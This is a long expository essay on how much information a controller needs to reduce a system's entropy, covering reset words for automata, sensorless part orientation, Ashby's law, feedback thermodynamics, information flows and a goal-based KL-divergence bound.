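Only b removes entropy. Pressing it repeatedly would remove just half a bit, because after the first press the dial is never at 3. The presses of a remove no entropy, but they turn the dial so that the next b merges two possible positions.

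The whole sequence, treated as one action, is fixed and takes all four positions to 0. The open-loop maximum is therefore 2 bits, I(X;C) is 0, and the extra reduction is 0, as for the marble in the bowl. But the dial's entropy would have stayed at 2 bits if nobody had touched it, and almost any other sequence would have left some of that entropy. This is the only one of the 512 possible nine-press sequences that works, and no shorter sequence does.

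In automata theory, a sequence of inputs is called a word, and a word that takes every state to the same state is a reset word. Our dial belongs to a family of automata that the mathematician Jan Černý introduced. He proved that the shortest reset word for the family's n-state member has (n − 1)² letters, or nine for four states (*List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds*, 2025). The Černý conjecture is that every n-state automaton with a reset word has one of at most (n − 1)² letters. It remains the central open problem in Marek Szykuła's survey of the field, *Synchronizing Automata* (2026).

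A controller that can see the dial needs at most three presses of a, and one and a half on average. Sensing reduces the number of presses, but both controllers remove the same 2 bits. Whether the sighted controller removes more entropy depends on how many presses we allow the blind one. With up to four presses, a blind controller can merge at most two positions into one, so the open-loop maximum is 1 bit and the sighted controller exceeds it by 1 bit. With five to eight presses, a blind controller can merge three positions, which reduces the difference to 0.42 bits, and with nine presses there is no difference.

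### Orienting parts without sensors

Factories have a practical version of the dial problem. Parts come out of a moulding machine lying at all angles, and an assembly robot needs them all to lie the same way. A camera could measure each part's orientation, but *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (Erdmann and Mason, 1988) describes a method that doesn't use one. A robot arm tilted a tray in a planned sequence, so that a part dropped into it slid into walls, along them and into corners. For some parts, there is a sequence that leaves only one possible orientation. Erdmann and Mason's planner used a simple model of sliding to search for such sequences, and they reported that "sometimes the programs work".

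Erdmann and Mason describe the method as using "mechanical decisions in place of environmental inquiries". A wall stops only a part that reaches it, much as button b moves the dial only from 3. The outcome depends on the part's position, even though nobody observes it. As *Primitive sets of nonnegative matrices and synchronizing automata* (2016) explains, the orientations correspond directly to the states of an automaton, the available actions to its letters, and a sequence that orients the part to a reset word.

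Kenneth Goldberg, in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* (1993), proved a guarantee for a class of parts. His robot's gripper has two parallel jaws that close on a flat part as far as they can and then open. Without friction, the part turns between the jaws until the gap between them can't get any smaller. A range of starting orientations leads to the same resting orientation, so a squeeze is a many-to-one action.

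A gripper can align a rectangle with sides in the ratio 3 to 2 by squeezing it twice. A squeeze brings the long sides against the jaws if the rectangle starts within about 56 degrees of that position, and the short sides otherwise. After the first squeeze, either pair of sides may be against the jaws. The gripper then turns by 45 degrees and squeezes again. In either case, the rectangle is now 45 degrees from having its long sides against the jaws, so the second squeeze brings it to that position. The plan still works if something knocks the rectangle out of line by up to about 11 degrees between the squeezes.

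For other shapes, Goldberg's algorithm works backwards. It finds the widest range of orientations that one squeeze takes to a single orientation. Then it looks for a wider range that a squeeze narrows enough to fit inside the first, and so on. Goldberg proved that it can always find a wider range, up to the limit set by symmetry. The gripper looks the same after half a turn, so a part with no symmetry can still end up in either of two opposite orientations, which leaves 1 bit of entropy. Pushing the part with one jaw before closing the other removes this bit.

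The guarantee depends on idealized mechanics, including slow movement, a rigid part and frictionless jaws. In tests at two universities, the plans that combined pushing and squeezing worked as predicted in almost all trials. Occasionally a part failed to turn all the way during the push.

The plan also depends on prior knowledge of the part. Goldberg's algorithm takes a list of the part's corners as input, and for pushing it also needs the centre of mass. Mason (1985), in *The Mechanics of Manipulation*, had already noted that a planner must be able to analyse the mechanics of the task to use such operations effectively.

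This requirement is weaker than it looks. In *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*, Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2018) kept the tilting tray but used random tilts instead of planned ones. They simulated an L-shaped Allen key, drew 43 random sequences of 50 tilts, and ran each sequence from 10,000 random starting positions. To measure entropy, they divided the key's possible positions and orientations into 64 cells. For 29 of the 43 sequences, every run ended in the same cell. The fastest sequence took eight tilts, compared with five for Erdmann and Mason's plan.

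The result was less robust when friction varied across the tray. The fastest sequence never reached zero entropy within 50 tilts on simulated trays with medium or high variation. When a real robot ran the same sequence, entropy started at about 3.9 bits and fell unevenly, and not as far as in the simulations. Even so, a random sequence often removes most of the uncertainty without anyone analysing the mechanics.

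The dial behaves similarly. If we toss a coin to choose between a and b at every press, it takes 50 presses on average before all four starting positions lead to the same position. But this counts as entropy reduction only if we keep the sequence and use it every time, as Mannam and colleagues did. With new coin tosses for each run, the dial would end up in different positions, and to someone who hadn't seen the presses, its entropy would fall only from 2 bits to about 1.95. Someone who keeps the sequence but doesn't know what the buttons do still has to look at the dial once to learn where the sequence leaves it.

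Blind control can also work by vibration. A pendulum balanced upright on its pivot normally falls over. If a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the upright position becomes stable, and friction brings the pendulum to rest there from nearby angles. For a weight on a light rod 10 cm long, with the pivot moving 1 cm either way, a little over 22 shakes a second is enough. The motor does the same thing whatever the pendulum does, so I(X;C) is 0.

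In this case, even a comparison with the no-action baseline doesn't show the controller's effect. An unshaken pendulum also comes to rest at a single angle, hanging down, so it loses just as much entropy. The motor changes the angle at which the pendulum settles, but entropy doesn't depend on that angle.

### Buffering in Ashby's law

Cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals, had a place for regulation without sensing from early on. In Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), regulation is a game played on a table. A disturbance picks the column, a regulator picks the row, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. (Ashby's own tables have the rows and columns the other way round.) One of his examples has five disturbances and four moves:

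| Regulator's move | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Disturbance 3 | Disturbance 4 | Disturbance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | b | a | d | d | d |
| β | d | d | a | b | a |
| γ | a | a | a | a | b |
| δ | a | d | a | b | d |

If the five disturbances are equally likely, they have 2.32 bits of entropy. A regulator that always plays γ gets outcome a four times out of five and b otherwise, so the outcomes have 0.72 bits. It has removed 1.60 bits without sensing the disturbance. To get a every time, it has to sense only whether disturbance 5 has occurred, and switch to β if it has. That takes 0.72 bits of information and removes the remaining 0.72 bits of entropy.

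Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can do. In its simplest form, no outcome occurs twice in the same row, and the regulator can cut the variety of outcomes only by varying its own moves. Ashby then relaxes this condition, and an extra term K appears for the variety that disappears even when the regulator always makes the same move. With D for the disturbance, R for the regulator's move and E for the outcome, his entropy version becomes

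H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

Since H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information I(D;R), we can rearrange this as

H(D) − H(E) ≤ K + I(D;R)

This has the same form as the bound that Touchette and Lloyd proved decades later, with K in place of the open-loop maximum. Ashby assumes a K that H(D|R) − H(E|R) never exceeds, whereas Touchette and Lloyd proved in 2004 that the open-loop maximum meets this requirement whatever the sensor. For a table with no randomness, the open-loop maximum is the logarithm of the largest number of times any outcome occurs in one row. In the table above, a occurs four times in the row for γ, so the maximum is 2 bits.

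Ashby wrote that the table may block some of the variety (the K term) while the regulator does nothing, and that this is occasionally enough for an organism to survive. An animal with a thick enough coat, for example, might survive the winter without reacting to the cold at all.

Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn call this passive effect, K, "buffering" in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (1993, revised 2001). They criticize a popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, because it leaves out K and doesn't hold in general. Their example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment with only two actions, moving at random more often or less often. This shows that a controller can manage with few actions, but it is a poor example of control without information, since bacteria such as *E. coli*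 sense their surroundings.

Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) use "control" more narrowly than "regulation". In *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, they define control as maintaining a goal by "active compensation of perturbations", which seems to exclude the thick coat. Someone could adopt this definition to exclude passive devices, but it wouldn't limit control to devices that sense. The motor under the upright pendulum has no sensor, yet it uses power to counteract every knock the pendulum receives.

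### Willems's door

The control theorist Jan Willems (1997) argued in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback* that even a passive device can be a controller. His example is an ordinary door closer, in which a spring pulls the door shut and a damper slows it so that it doesn't bang.

Willems treats the door as a mass M with opening angle θ. A person may push it with force F, and the mechanism adds a force of its own, which depends on its mass m, its damping d and the stiffness k of its spring:

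Mθ″ = F + F_mechanism

F_mechanism = −(mθ″ + dθ′ + kθ)

Here θ′ is the speed at which the angle changes and θ″ is its acceleration. Together, the two equations give

(M + m)θ″ + dθ′ + kθ = F

The designer chooses a light mechanism, a spring that is strong but not too hard to push against, and enough damping to let the door close quickly and gently. Willems calls this "a perfect elementary example of a controller design".

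The door and the mechanism push on each other, and treating the force on the mechanism as the cause and its movement as the effect makes as much physical sense as the reverse. We could still read the second equation as feedback, with the angle as a measurement and the force as the response. The mechanism would then be a controller that differentiates its measurement twice. Control engineers avoid doing this because it amplifies sensor noise, but no such amplification occurs in a real door closer.

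Willems therefore proposes that control is interconnection. Each device allows some movements and rules out others. When we join two devices, only the movements that both allow remain. To control a system is to attach something to it so that the remaining movements are the ones we want. He considers control with sensors, computers and motors an important special case.

The door and its closer play symmetric roles in the equations, so the equations do not identify which one is the controller. Willems says we can tell them apart only by understanding how the combined system came into existence "as a purposeful system". Entropies and mutual information do not include that history.

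Suppose we can distinguish eight opening angles of a door, all equally likely. If the hinges have no friction, a door at rest stays where it is, so the unaided entropy reduction is 0. With a closer attached, the door always shuts, which reduces the entropy by 3 bits. Attaching the closer is a fixed action, so the extra reduction is 0. We could raise the extra reduction by treating the closer's force as C, as with the spring described as a controller, but the closer has no sensor link to cut.

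Willems's example shows that engineers face the same problem whether or not the device they choose has a sensor. They want a door, a car or a furnace to behave in a certain way, and they look for something to attach to it that will make it do so. The example doesn't settle how to use the word "control", so a defender of the proposal can still say that a door closer is good design and not control.

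### Information gathered in advance

The proposal's best defence is that blind controllers do use information, but it was gathered earlier. Whoever worked out the nine presses knew what the buttons do. Goldberg's planner had the locations of the part's corners, and the designer of the door closer knew roughly how heavy doors are. The information behind the animal's coat accumulated through natural selection over many generations. If we counted all this information, the link between control and information might still hold.

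The planner can have mutual information with buttons a and b only if they could have worked in more than one way. Otherwise there is no uncertainty about them to remove, and the mutual information is zero. So suppose that the factory wires half of its dials normally and half with the two buttons swapped, and that we include the wiring in the system's state. The position has 2 bits of entropy and the wiring has 1, for a total of 3 bits. The wiring never changes, so no controller can remove more than the 2 bits in the position.

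If we allow nine presses, a controller that has seen the wiring diagram can use the right reset word for each dial. It has 1 bit of information about the state and removes 2 bits of entropy. A controller without the diagram can do no better than guess which of the two reset words to use. Its word removes 2 bits if it matches the wiring and 0.5 bits if it doesn't, for an average of 1.25 bits. Seeing the diagram therefore adds 0.75 bits of reduction.

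None of this shows up in the extra reduction. The open-loop maximum covers every start, including the one where the wiring is certainly normal and only the position is uncertain. From there, a fixed word removes 2 bits. The theorem therefore says

2 ≤ 2 + 1

and the certified information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. The wiring plays the same part as the password to the memory register. Narrowing the range of starts doesn't help either. The baseline has to cover the starts that remain possible once the controller has chosen its word, and these are exactly the ones with known wiring and an unknown position.

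We might instead leave the wiring out of the state and calculate the baseline for a controller that doesn't know the wiring. No sequence of nine presses resets both kinds of dial, so this baseline is below 2 bits, and the controller with the diagram exceeds it by using what it knows. But that controller has no information about the dial's position, so I(X;C) is zero and its reduction also exceeds the baseline plus I(X;C), which violates the bound. The theorem needs the table that applies when the controller chooses a given word. If the controller chooses its word by the wiring, that table isn't the average over both wirings.

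The reply also overstates how much anyone has to know. These 19 presses bring the dial to 0 whichever way the factory wired it:

baaabaaab abbbabbba a

The first nine presses reset a normal dial, and the next nine reset a swapped one. The last press moves the normal dial from 3 to 0 and leaves the swapped one at 0. We can join reset words in the same way for any list of possible wirings that each have one. The combined sequence leaves only one possible position for each wiring, because a reset word works from any position and further presses can't split one position into two. With 19 presses available, having the wiring diagram saves time but removes no additional entropy.

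Planning can be hard even with the full table. Goldberg cites a proof by David Eppstein that finding the shortest reset word is, in general, NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for all large automata. Two planners can know the same table when only one has done the calculation. I(X;C) is zero for both, and so is their information about the wiring if only one wiring was ever possible.

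So the bound measures the information a controller has about the system's state, and it can leave out what the controller or its designer knows about the dynamics, even when we include the dynamics in the state. Appealing to evolution has the same problem. Over many generations, natural selection can make the thickness of a species' coat correlate with its climate, but that correlation is across species and climates. One animal's fixed coat still carries no information about whether tonight will be cold.

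## Processes that run over time and what they cost

A thermostat switches the heating on and off all winter, but the theorem covers only one round of sensing and acting. We could apply it to each round in turn, but by the second round a controller may have information about the system that did not come from a sensor.

### Information from the controller's own actions

Suppose the cart is certain to start at station 0 of the ring. A controller with no sensor moves it a random number of stations, from 0 to 7, and records the number. In the next round, it moves the cart back by the same amount. The first move raises the entropy from 0 bits to 3, and the second lowers it back to 0.

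The controller never sensed the cart and only kept a record of what it had done, but the second round, taken alone, looks like perfect feedback control. The cart's exact position can be read from the controller's setting, so I(X;C) is 3 bits. The open-loop maximum is still 0, so all 3 bits of reduction are extra. The theorem holds, since 3 ≤ 0 + 3.

A blind controller that operates continuously can become correlated with the system only if its actions vary from run to run. Such a correlation is a problem for the definition of blind control as control with I(X;C) = 0. Touchette and Lloyd wrote in 2004 that an open-loop controller that operates continuously must be correlated with the system to control it purposefully, but "must" is too strong. The nine presses that reset the dial are the same in every run, and a setting that never varies can't correlate with anything, so I(X;C) stays at 0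 throughout.

Applying the theorem round by round can also count the same information twice. If a controller reads which half of the ring the cart is on, and reads it again before the cart moves, each reading gives 1 bit of information about the cart, but the two together still give only 1 bit.

Adding up the theorem over N rounds gives

H(X₁) − H(X_{N+1}) ≤ N·ΔH_open^max + Σ I(X_k;C_k)

where X_k and C_k are the states of the system and the controller in round k. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, calls a bound of this kind "very weak" and adds that it may fail because it omits correlations with earlier measurements. It is certainly weak. But the version above can't fail if X includes everything about the system that affects its next state, because the one-round theorem holds however the correlation between X and C arose. Bania's version can fail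 because its baseline is the best blind strategy from the same start, and the harsh string-guessing game breaks that version even in a single round.

### Counting only new information

Touchette and Lloyd's repair is to condition everything on the controller's past settings:

H(X_k|past) − H(X_{k+1}|past) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X_k;C_k|past)

The last term is a conditional mutual information, the number of bits the current setting adds about the system beyond what all the earlier settings give. In the second round on the ring, the past setting already gives the cart's position, so the current one adds nothing and both sides are 0.

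We can prove this version by applying the one-round theorem separately to each possible past and then averaging the results, so the theorem covers controllers with memory. The open-loop term must account for anything the past has changed that X leaves out, such as the cart's speed if X is only its position.

After the repair, the left-hand side is the entropy reduction for an observer who has followed the controller's settings up to that point. Touchette and Lloyd had required control to reduce entropy for everyone, and the left-hand side no longer measures that. For someone who knows nothing about the controller, the second round on the ring still removes 3 bits.

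Conditioning also makes it possible to define a rate. Suppose a controller always has 2 bits of information about a slowly changing temperature. If we credit it with 2 bits at every reading, ten readings a second give 20 bits per second and a thousand give 2,000, although it learns hardly anything new. With only the new information counted, dividing by the time between readings and letting that time shrink to zero gives

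rate of entropy reduction ≤ open-loop rate + rate of new information

Touchette and Lloyd also require the limit to exist, but it doesn't always. Suppose a bit flips at random about once a second, and a controller with a perfect sensor checks it at regular intervals and resets it to 0 if it has flipped. The controller gathers 4.4 bits of new information per second with ten checks a second, 11.4 with a thousand and 18 with a hundred thousand. The rate keeps rising because more frequent checks determine the time of each flip more precisely, and specifying an exact time would take infinitely many bits.

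### A pump that runs on information

Cao and Feito (2008), in *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems*, reached the same conditional quantity from the physics of repeated feedback. They found that the controller's information lowers the system's average entropy over M rounds by a total of

Σ I(X_k;C_k|C₁, …, C_{k−1})

This sum is zero for a blind controller. If the system's state and the earlier actions determine each action, the sum simplifies to the entropy of the whole sequence of actions, H(C₁, …, C_M). We can then calculate the reduction from a log of the actions without looking at the system. But we can't tell from the log whether the controller senses the system. A blind controller that tosses a coin in every round produces a log with one bit of entropy per round but has no information about the system.

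Cao and Feito's example is a particle that heat jostles along a row of sites while a force f pulls it to the left. At each step, the particle jumps right with probability α = 1/(1 + e^f), and otherwise jumps left unless a barrier blocks it. A controller watches the particle and raises a barrier behind it whenever it jumps right, so that it can't jump back. The particle moves right, against the force, although the controller never pushes it. No schedule for raising the barriers without watching the particle would achieve this.

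The table applies their formulas to three forces. Energies are in units of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, and information is in nats. Efficiency is the work divided by the product of kT and the information.

| Force f | Chance of a jump right | New information per step (nats) | Work per step (kT) | Maximum efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.66 | 0.19 | 28% |
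| 1 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 46% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.19 | 0.14 | 75% |

The pump's entropy change also depends on the observer. With f = 1, the controller gathers about 84 bits of information over 100 steps, which removes the same amount of entropy by Cao and Feito's measure. For someone who can't see the barriers, the particle's entropy has risen by about 4.2 bits, because it started at a known site and could now be at any of several dozen. Each jump makes the particle's position uncertain again, and the new information removes that uncertainty only for someone who has it.

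Bania defines a strategy as open-loop if the mutual information between the system's trajectory and the sequence of control actions is zero, and proves that a strategy can cost less than the best open-loop one only if this information is positive. Positive information doesn't guarantee a lower cost, because the trajectory includes the effects of the actions. Suppose a controller with a broken sensor acts on the static it receives. It can't observe the system, but after its first action the trajectory correlates with what it did, so its strategy is closed-loop by Bania's definition.

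In their 2012 paper on open problems, Cao and Feito considered a single round of feedback largely understood, but not repeated feedback. They asked how their result relates to the physicist Wojciech Zurek's account of the energy needed to erase a controller's memory. They also wanted bounds on other measures of performance, such as a pump's speed or power, in terms of new information per unit of time. They left open the case of a controller that acts continuously, where the entropy of continuous quantities makes the limit hard to take. Researchers have since made progress on continuous control, including Leighton and colleagues' 2026 bound on how fast a controller must receive information.

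### Where the entropy goes

A blind controller can reduce a system's entropy without information, but not without cost. As with the freezing water, the entropy has to go somewhere. In their 2000 letter, Touchette and Lloyd conclude that an open-loop reduction of ΔH requires the controller and the environment together to gain at least ΔH. This follows from the entropy balance in their proof. With B for everything outside the system, and no initial correlation between the two,

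H(B') − H(B) = ΔH + I(X';B')

and the last term can't be negative.

For the marble in the bowl, the gain takes the form of heat. Each bit requires the release of at least kT ln 2 of heat, so the marble's 3 bits require about 8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A 5-gram marble that rolls down 5 centimetres releases about 0.0025 joules, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ times the minimum.

If the controller already has information about the system, the initial correlation I(X;B) reduces the entropy the rest must gain. A controller with full information can clear a register without adding any entropy elsewhere, which is the last of the three methods on Daniel C's list.

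Physicists usually express this gain as work. At constant temperature, the most work a system can deliver is the fall in its free energy, F, which is its energy minus its temperature times its entropy. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, proved that feedback raises this limit to

W ≤ −ΔF + kT·I

with the information I in nats. An engine that the physicist Leo Szilard imagined in 1929 reaches the limit. A single molecule moves about in a box at constant temperature. The controller puts a partition in the middle, measures which half the molecule is in, and lets it push the partition back as it expands into the whole box. The molecule ends as it began, so ΔF is 0, but it has delivered kT ln 2 of work for one bit of information.

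Equality requires that the system end in thermal equilibrium and that the state after the feedback not depend on the measurement's outcome. The second condition corresponds to the requirement that the controller leave no correlation unused. The two results are similar because Sagawa and Ueda include the surrounding heat baths in the system whose entropy they follow, so every fixed action is one-to-one and can't reduce that entropy. Their proof then limits the total reduction to the information gained by measurement, as Touchette and Lloyd's theorem does when the open-loop maximum is 0.

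Feedback also requires an entropy increase elsewhere, because the controller has to acquire and store information. Horowitz and Esposito (2014), in *Thermodynamics with continuous information flow*, track entropy during measurement and feedback. During measurement, the entropy of the controller's memory and its surroundings must rise by at least I, the information acquired. During feedback, the entropy of the system and its surroundings can fall by at most I. The two information terms cancel when added, so total entropy can't fall. If the controller is to start again with a blank memory, the compensating entropy increase comes when it erases the old record. *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines* (2012), a review of the field, explains that including this increase restores the ordinary second law. Jacobs (2009), in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and Quantum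 Feedback Control*, likewise finds that the second law holds when the controller is treated as a quantum system.

The same accounting applies to the particle pump. Zurek showed that a controller can compress its record before erasing it, so erasure requires work only for the information that remains after compression. With f = 1, this work is still 0.58 kT per step, about twice the 0.27 kT that the pump delivers.

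Entropy rises elsewhere both when a pond freezes and when a Szilard engine runs, so that increase can't separate control from self-organization. But Sagawa and Ueda's accounting suggests another baseline for the proposal. If X includes the heat baths, freezing doesn't lower its entropy, because the surroundings gain at least as much entropy as the water loses. Blind actions don't lower it either, so any reduction that remains must come from information.

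This baseline would be useless for ordinary controllers. If a thermostat gathers one bit per second at room temperature, that information can offset at most about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat per second, while the heater may supply 1,000. The total entropy of the room and its surroundings would rise with or without the sensor. The result also depends on leaving the controller's memory out of X, because including it eliminates the reduction.

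### Information flow without a named controller

Horowitz and Esposito's main result concerns systems that run by themselves on a steady supply of energy. One of their opening examples is the steam-engine governor, which senses and acts at the same time, making the two hard to separate.

They divide such a system into two parts, here called X and C. Each part jumps at random between its own states, at rates that depend on the state of the other, but the two never jump at the same instant. Any change in the mutual information therefore happens during a jump by X or a jump by C:

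rate of change of I(X;C) = (change due to X's jumps) + (change due to C's jumps)

The two terms are the information flows, which have a direction, unlike the mutual information. Horowitz and Esposito describe C as measuring X when C's jumps tend to increase the mutual information. When X's jumps tend to decrease it, X is either using the information or merely destroying it.

They prove a second law for each part. The entropy of X and its surroundings must rise at least as fast as X's jumps increase the mutual information. If X's jumps decrease the mutual information, that entropy can fall, but no faster than the jumps decrease the information. In a steady state, the mutual information is constant, so one part's jumps increase it as fast as the other's decrease it. The entropy of one part and its surroundings therefore rises at least as fast as the entropy of the other and its surroundings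 can fall. In one example, electrons hop on and off a quantum dot, a tiny island between two electrical contacts. A second dot responds to whether the first is occupied and changes how easily electrons hop. With suitable settings, electrons move through the first dot against the voltage. To someone who can't see the second dot, the first appears to violate the second law.

Physicists often treat this apparent violation of the second law as the signature of a Maxwell's demon, but it can't be used to identify governors or thermostats. *Information flows in macroscopic Maxwell's demons* (2022) reports that in any autonomous two-part system with a macroscopic limit, the information flow doesn't grow in proportion to the system's size, so above some finite size the system stops working as a demon.

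The flow itself might still be a sign of sensing. To test this, suppose a cat and a mouse move between two rooms. When they are in different rooms, the cat moves to the mouse's room at some average rate. When they are in the same room, the mouse leaves at some average rate. Neither makes any other moves. X is the mouse's room and C is the cat's.

| Cat follows (per minute) | Mouse flees (per minute) | Time in the same room | I(X;C) (bits) | Flow due to the cat (bits per minute) | Flow due to the mouse (bits per minute) |
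|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.53 | +2.85 | −2.85 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.53 | −2.85 | +2.85 |

The cat and the mouse each sense and respond to the other in every row. Yet in Horowitz and Esposito's description, the faster one measures the other, and neither measures anything when they are equally fast. The information flow depends on which of them does more to keep their positions correlated. It can be zero even though covering the cat's eyes would change how the cat moves.

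Information can also flow in cases that nobody would call control. A wall thermometer follows random changes in a room's temperature. Its movements keep increasing the mutual information between the thermometer and the room, while the room's changes keep decreasing it. Information flows steadily and the thermometer senses the room, but the thermometer has no effect on the room.

A flow also doesn't have to involve a sensor in the ordinary sense. Suppose two tiny magnets start out flipping between up and down at random, independently of each other. Heat then makes each flip at a rate that depends on the other's direction, until they agree nine times out of ten. The mutual information rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, and by symmetry each magnet's flips account for half of the rise, so each counts as measuring the other. Requiring a steady flow would exclude the magnets, because their flow stops at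 thermal equilibrium, but it would also exclude a firefly that looks at another once and matches its flash, as well as the equally fast cat and mouse.

Information flow restricts how we may divide a system. The made-up controller that always equals the dial's position isn't allowed as C, because it would have to jump whenever the dial did. This rules out one of the descriptions that caused trouble when no controller was specified. But many divisions remain. In a block of magnets that flip one at a time, any group can be X and the rest C. Horowitz (2015), in *Multipartite information flow for multiple Maxwell demons*, extends the account to many parts, with a flow between each part and all the others. He finds that only a part's neighbours can influence its thermodynamics. This narrows down the flows that matter, but someone still has to choose the parts. If we treat the cat and the mouse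 as one system, it has four states and no internal information flow.

So information flow gives a principled account of how parts exchange information, but only once we have chosen the parts. Horowitz and Esposito also introduce a method for judging whether two coupled systems interact mainly by exchanging energy or mainly through information. This distinction resembles the one between clocks on a shared beam and fireflies that see each other's flashes, and both are matters of degree.

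## Other ways to measure what the controller's information contributes

A blind action can set the open-loop maximum even if it defeats the controller's purpose. An August 2026 LessWrong post illustrates this with an agent that has to run an errand. It rains on half of all days, and the agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. The outcome Y is 1 if the agent goes out suitably equipped and 0 otherwise.

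Suppose the agent is suitably equipped on 99% of wet days and 99% of dry days. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the outcome has 0.08 bits, so the reduction is 0.92 bits. But an agent that always stays at home makes Y certain to be 0, so the open-loop maximum is the full 1 bit. The certified information is therefore 0.92 − 1 = −0.08 bits. Even an agent that never made a mistake would have a certified information of 0. Narrowing the range of starts doesn't help, because staying at home removes the full bit from the actual start.

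Certain failure has the same low entropy as certain success, so the post uses closeness to a goal instead and proves a bound like Touchette and Lloyd's for that measure. The post has not been peer reviewed, and its author made significant use of two AI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in working out the proofs. But the main inequality is short enough to check by hand.

### Distance from a goal

The goal is a probability distribution G over outcomes. The usual measure of how far an actual distribution P is from G is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

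D(G‖P) = Σ G(y) log₂ [G(y) / P(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. It grows as P gives less probability to the outcomes that G calls for, and is infinite if P rules one of them out. A policy π is a set of probabilities p(c|x) for choosing each action c in each state x. Its loss is the divergence for each starting state, averaged over the states:

L(π) = Σ p(x) D(G‖p(y|x))

For the errand, G assigns probability 1 to Y = 1, so the divergence is −log₂ of the chance of being suitably equipped in that weather. The 99% agent has a loss of 0.0145 bits. Staying at home has an infinite loss, so it can no longer set the baseline. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella has a loss of 1 bit, and no blind policy does better.

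The goal can be a distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome. The post gives the example of a poker player with a fairly strong hand, whose best strategy is to raise, call and fold in fixed proportions. Always doing the same thing would reduce the entropy of the player's actions but make the player easy to exploit. A goal distribution can also distinguish a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees from one stuck at 40.

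The loss is infinite if an agent always fails in one kind of weather, and the bound then gives no information about what the agent knows. Always taking the umbrella succeeds on half of all days, as often as tossing a coin, but its loss is infinite because it fails on every dry day. An agent that handles rain and sun perfectly but never copes with hail also has an infinite loss, even if it hails only once in ten years.

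### Blurring a policy

To find out what the dependence on the state contributes, the post compares a policy with a "blurred" version of itself. The blurred policy takes each action as often as the original does, but without regard to the state:

p̄(c) = Σ p(x) p(c|x)

If the agent takes the umbrella on half of all days, its blurred version takes it equally often, but on random days. Blurring can also be partial. If the agent has a calendar as well as a view of the sky, the blurred version can still depend on the season but not on the sky. The bound then covers only the information the agent has beyond the season.

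Let L be the policy's loss and L̄ the loss of its blurred version. Blurring raises the loss by

L̄ − L = Σ p(x) Σ G(y) log₂ [p(y|x) / p̄(y|x)]

where p̄(y|x) is the chance of outcome y in state x under the blurred policy. If the policy meets its goal exactly, G(y) equals p(y|x) and the inner sum is the KL divergence between the outcomes of the two policies. Both policies act through the same actuation channel, and passing two distributions through the same channel can't move them further apart. So this divergence is at most the divergence between the actions themselves, and the average of that over the states is exactly I(X;C). For a policy with no loss, therefore,

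L̄ ≤ I(X;C)

An agent that is always suitably equipped must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather, where the entropy bound certified none.

If the policy sometimes misses its goal, G(y) and p(y|x) differ, and the bound needs a correction. Following the steps of the proof gives

L̄ − L ≤ I(X;C) + 2√(L·I(X;C)) + log₂(1/p_min)·√(L·ln 2 / 2)

with p_min as the probability of the least likely state. It enters because the blurred policy takes each action at least p(x) times as often as the original does in state x, which limits how much less likely any outcome can become. Both parts of the correction disappear when L is zero.

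For the 99% agent, L̄ is 1 bit and p_min is 1/2, so the formula gives a lower bound of about 0.71 bits on the agent's information. If its only mistakes are taking the umbrella on dry days or leaving it behind on wet ones, it actually has 0.92 bits.

An observer who knows the agent's success rate can avoid the correction by leaving out the goal and using the divergence between the two policies' outcomes. That divergence is also at most I(X;C), and here it equals the full 0.92 bits. But it would be the same for an agent that was wrongly equipped on 99% of days, so measuring information through success requires the correction.

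### Why the correction has to stay

Without the correction, the bound would be L̄ − L ≤ I(X;C). The umbrella agent violates this at every success rate between 50% and 100%:

| Days suitably equipped | Information I(X;C) (bits) | Loss L (bits) | Loss avoided, L̄ − L (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.415 | 0.585 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.0145 | 0.986 |
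| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At 51%, the agent avoids about a hundred times as much loss as it has information. A slight dependence on the weather improves the chance of success in proportion to the strength of the dependence, but the information grows only with the square of that strength.

The correction shrinks with the square root of L, and for some goals it can't shrink any faster. Suppose a controller can keep or flip a fair bit, and its goal is for the bit to end at 1 with 90% probability. If it achieves 89%, the loss avoided exceeds the information by 0.030 bits. At 89.9%, the excess is 0.0032 bits. The loss itself has fallen by a factor of about 95, but the excess only by a factor of about ten. This example shows directly that a correction of this order is necessary, whereas the post argues that the term isn't a by-product of a crude proof by stating a variant with a sharp coefficient,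 which it leaves unproved.

### Finding the best blind policy

An observer who doesn't know how often the controller takes each action can't calculate the blurred policy. The blurred policy is blind, so its loss, L̄, is at least L*, the smallest loss of any blind policy. Replacing L̄ with L* therefore gives a weaker bound that the observer can calculate using only the starting distribution, the actuation channel, the goal and the policy's loss.

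The difference can be large. The post describes a classifier that labels pictures of cats and dogs, and can also defer to existing labels. If those labels are 99% accurate, always deferring has a loss of only 0.0145 bits, so L* certifies almost no information for a classifier that looks at the pictures and never makes a mistake. Because that classifier never defers, its blurred version labels pictures at random, with a loss of 1 bit, which certifies the whole bit. Deferring works as a blind action only because whoever wrote the labels had already looked at the pictures.

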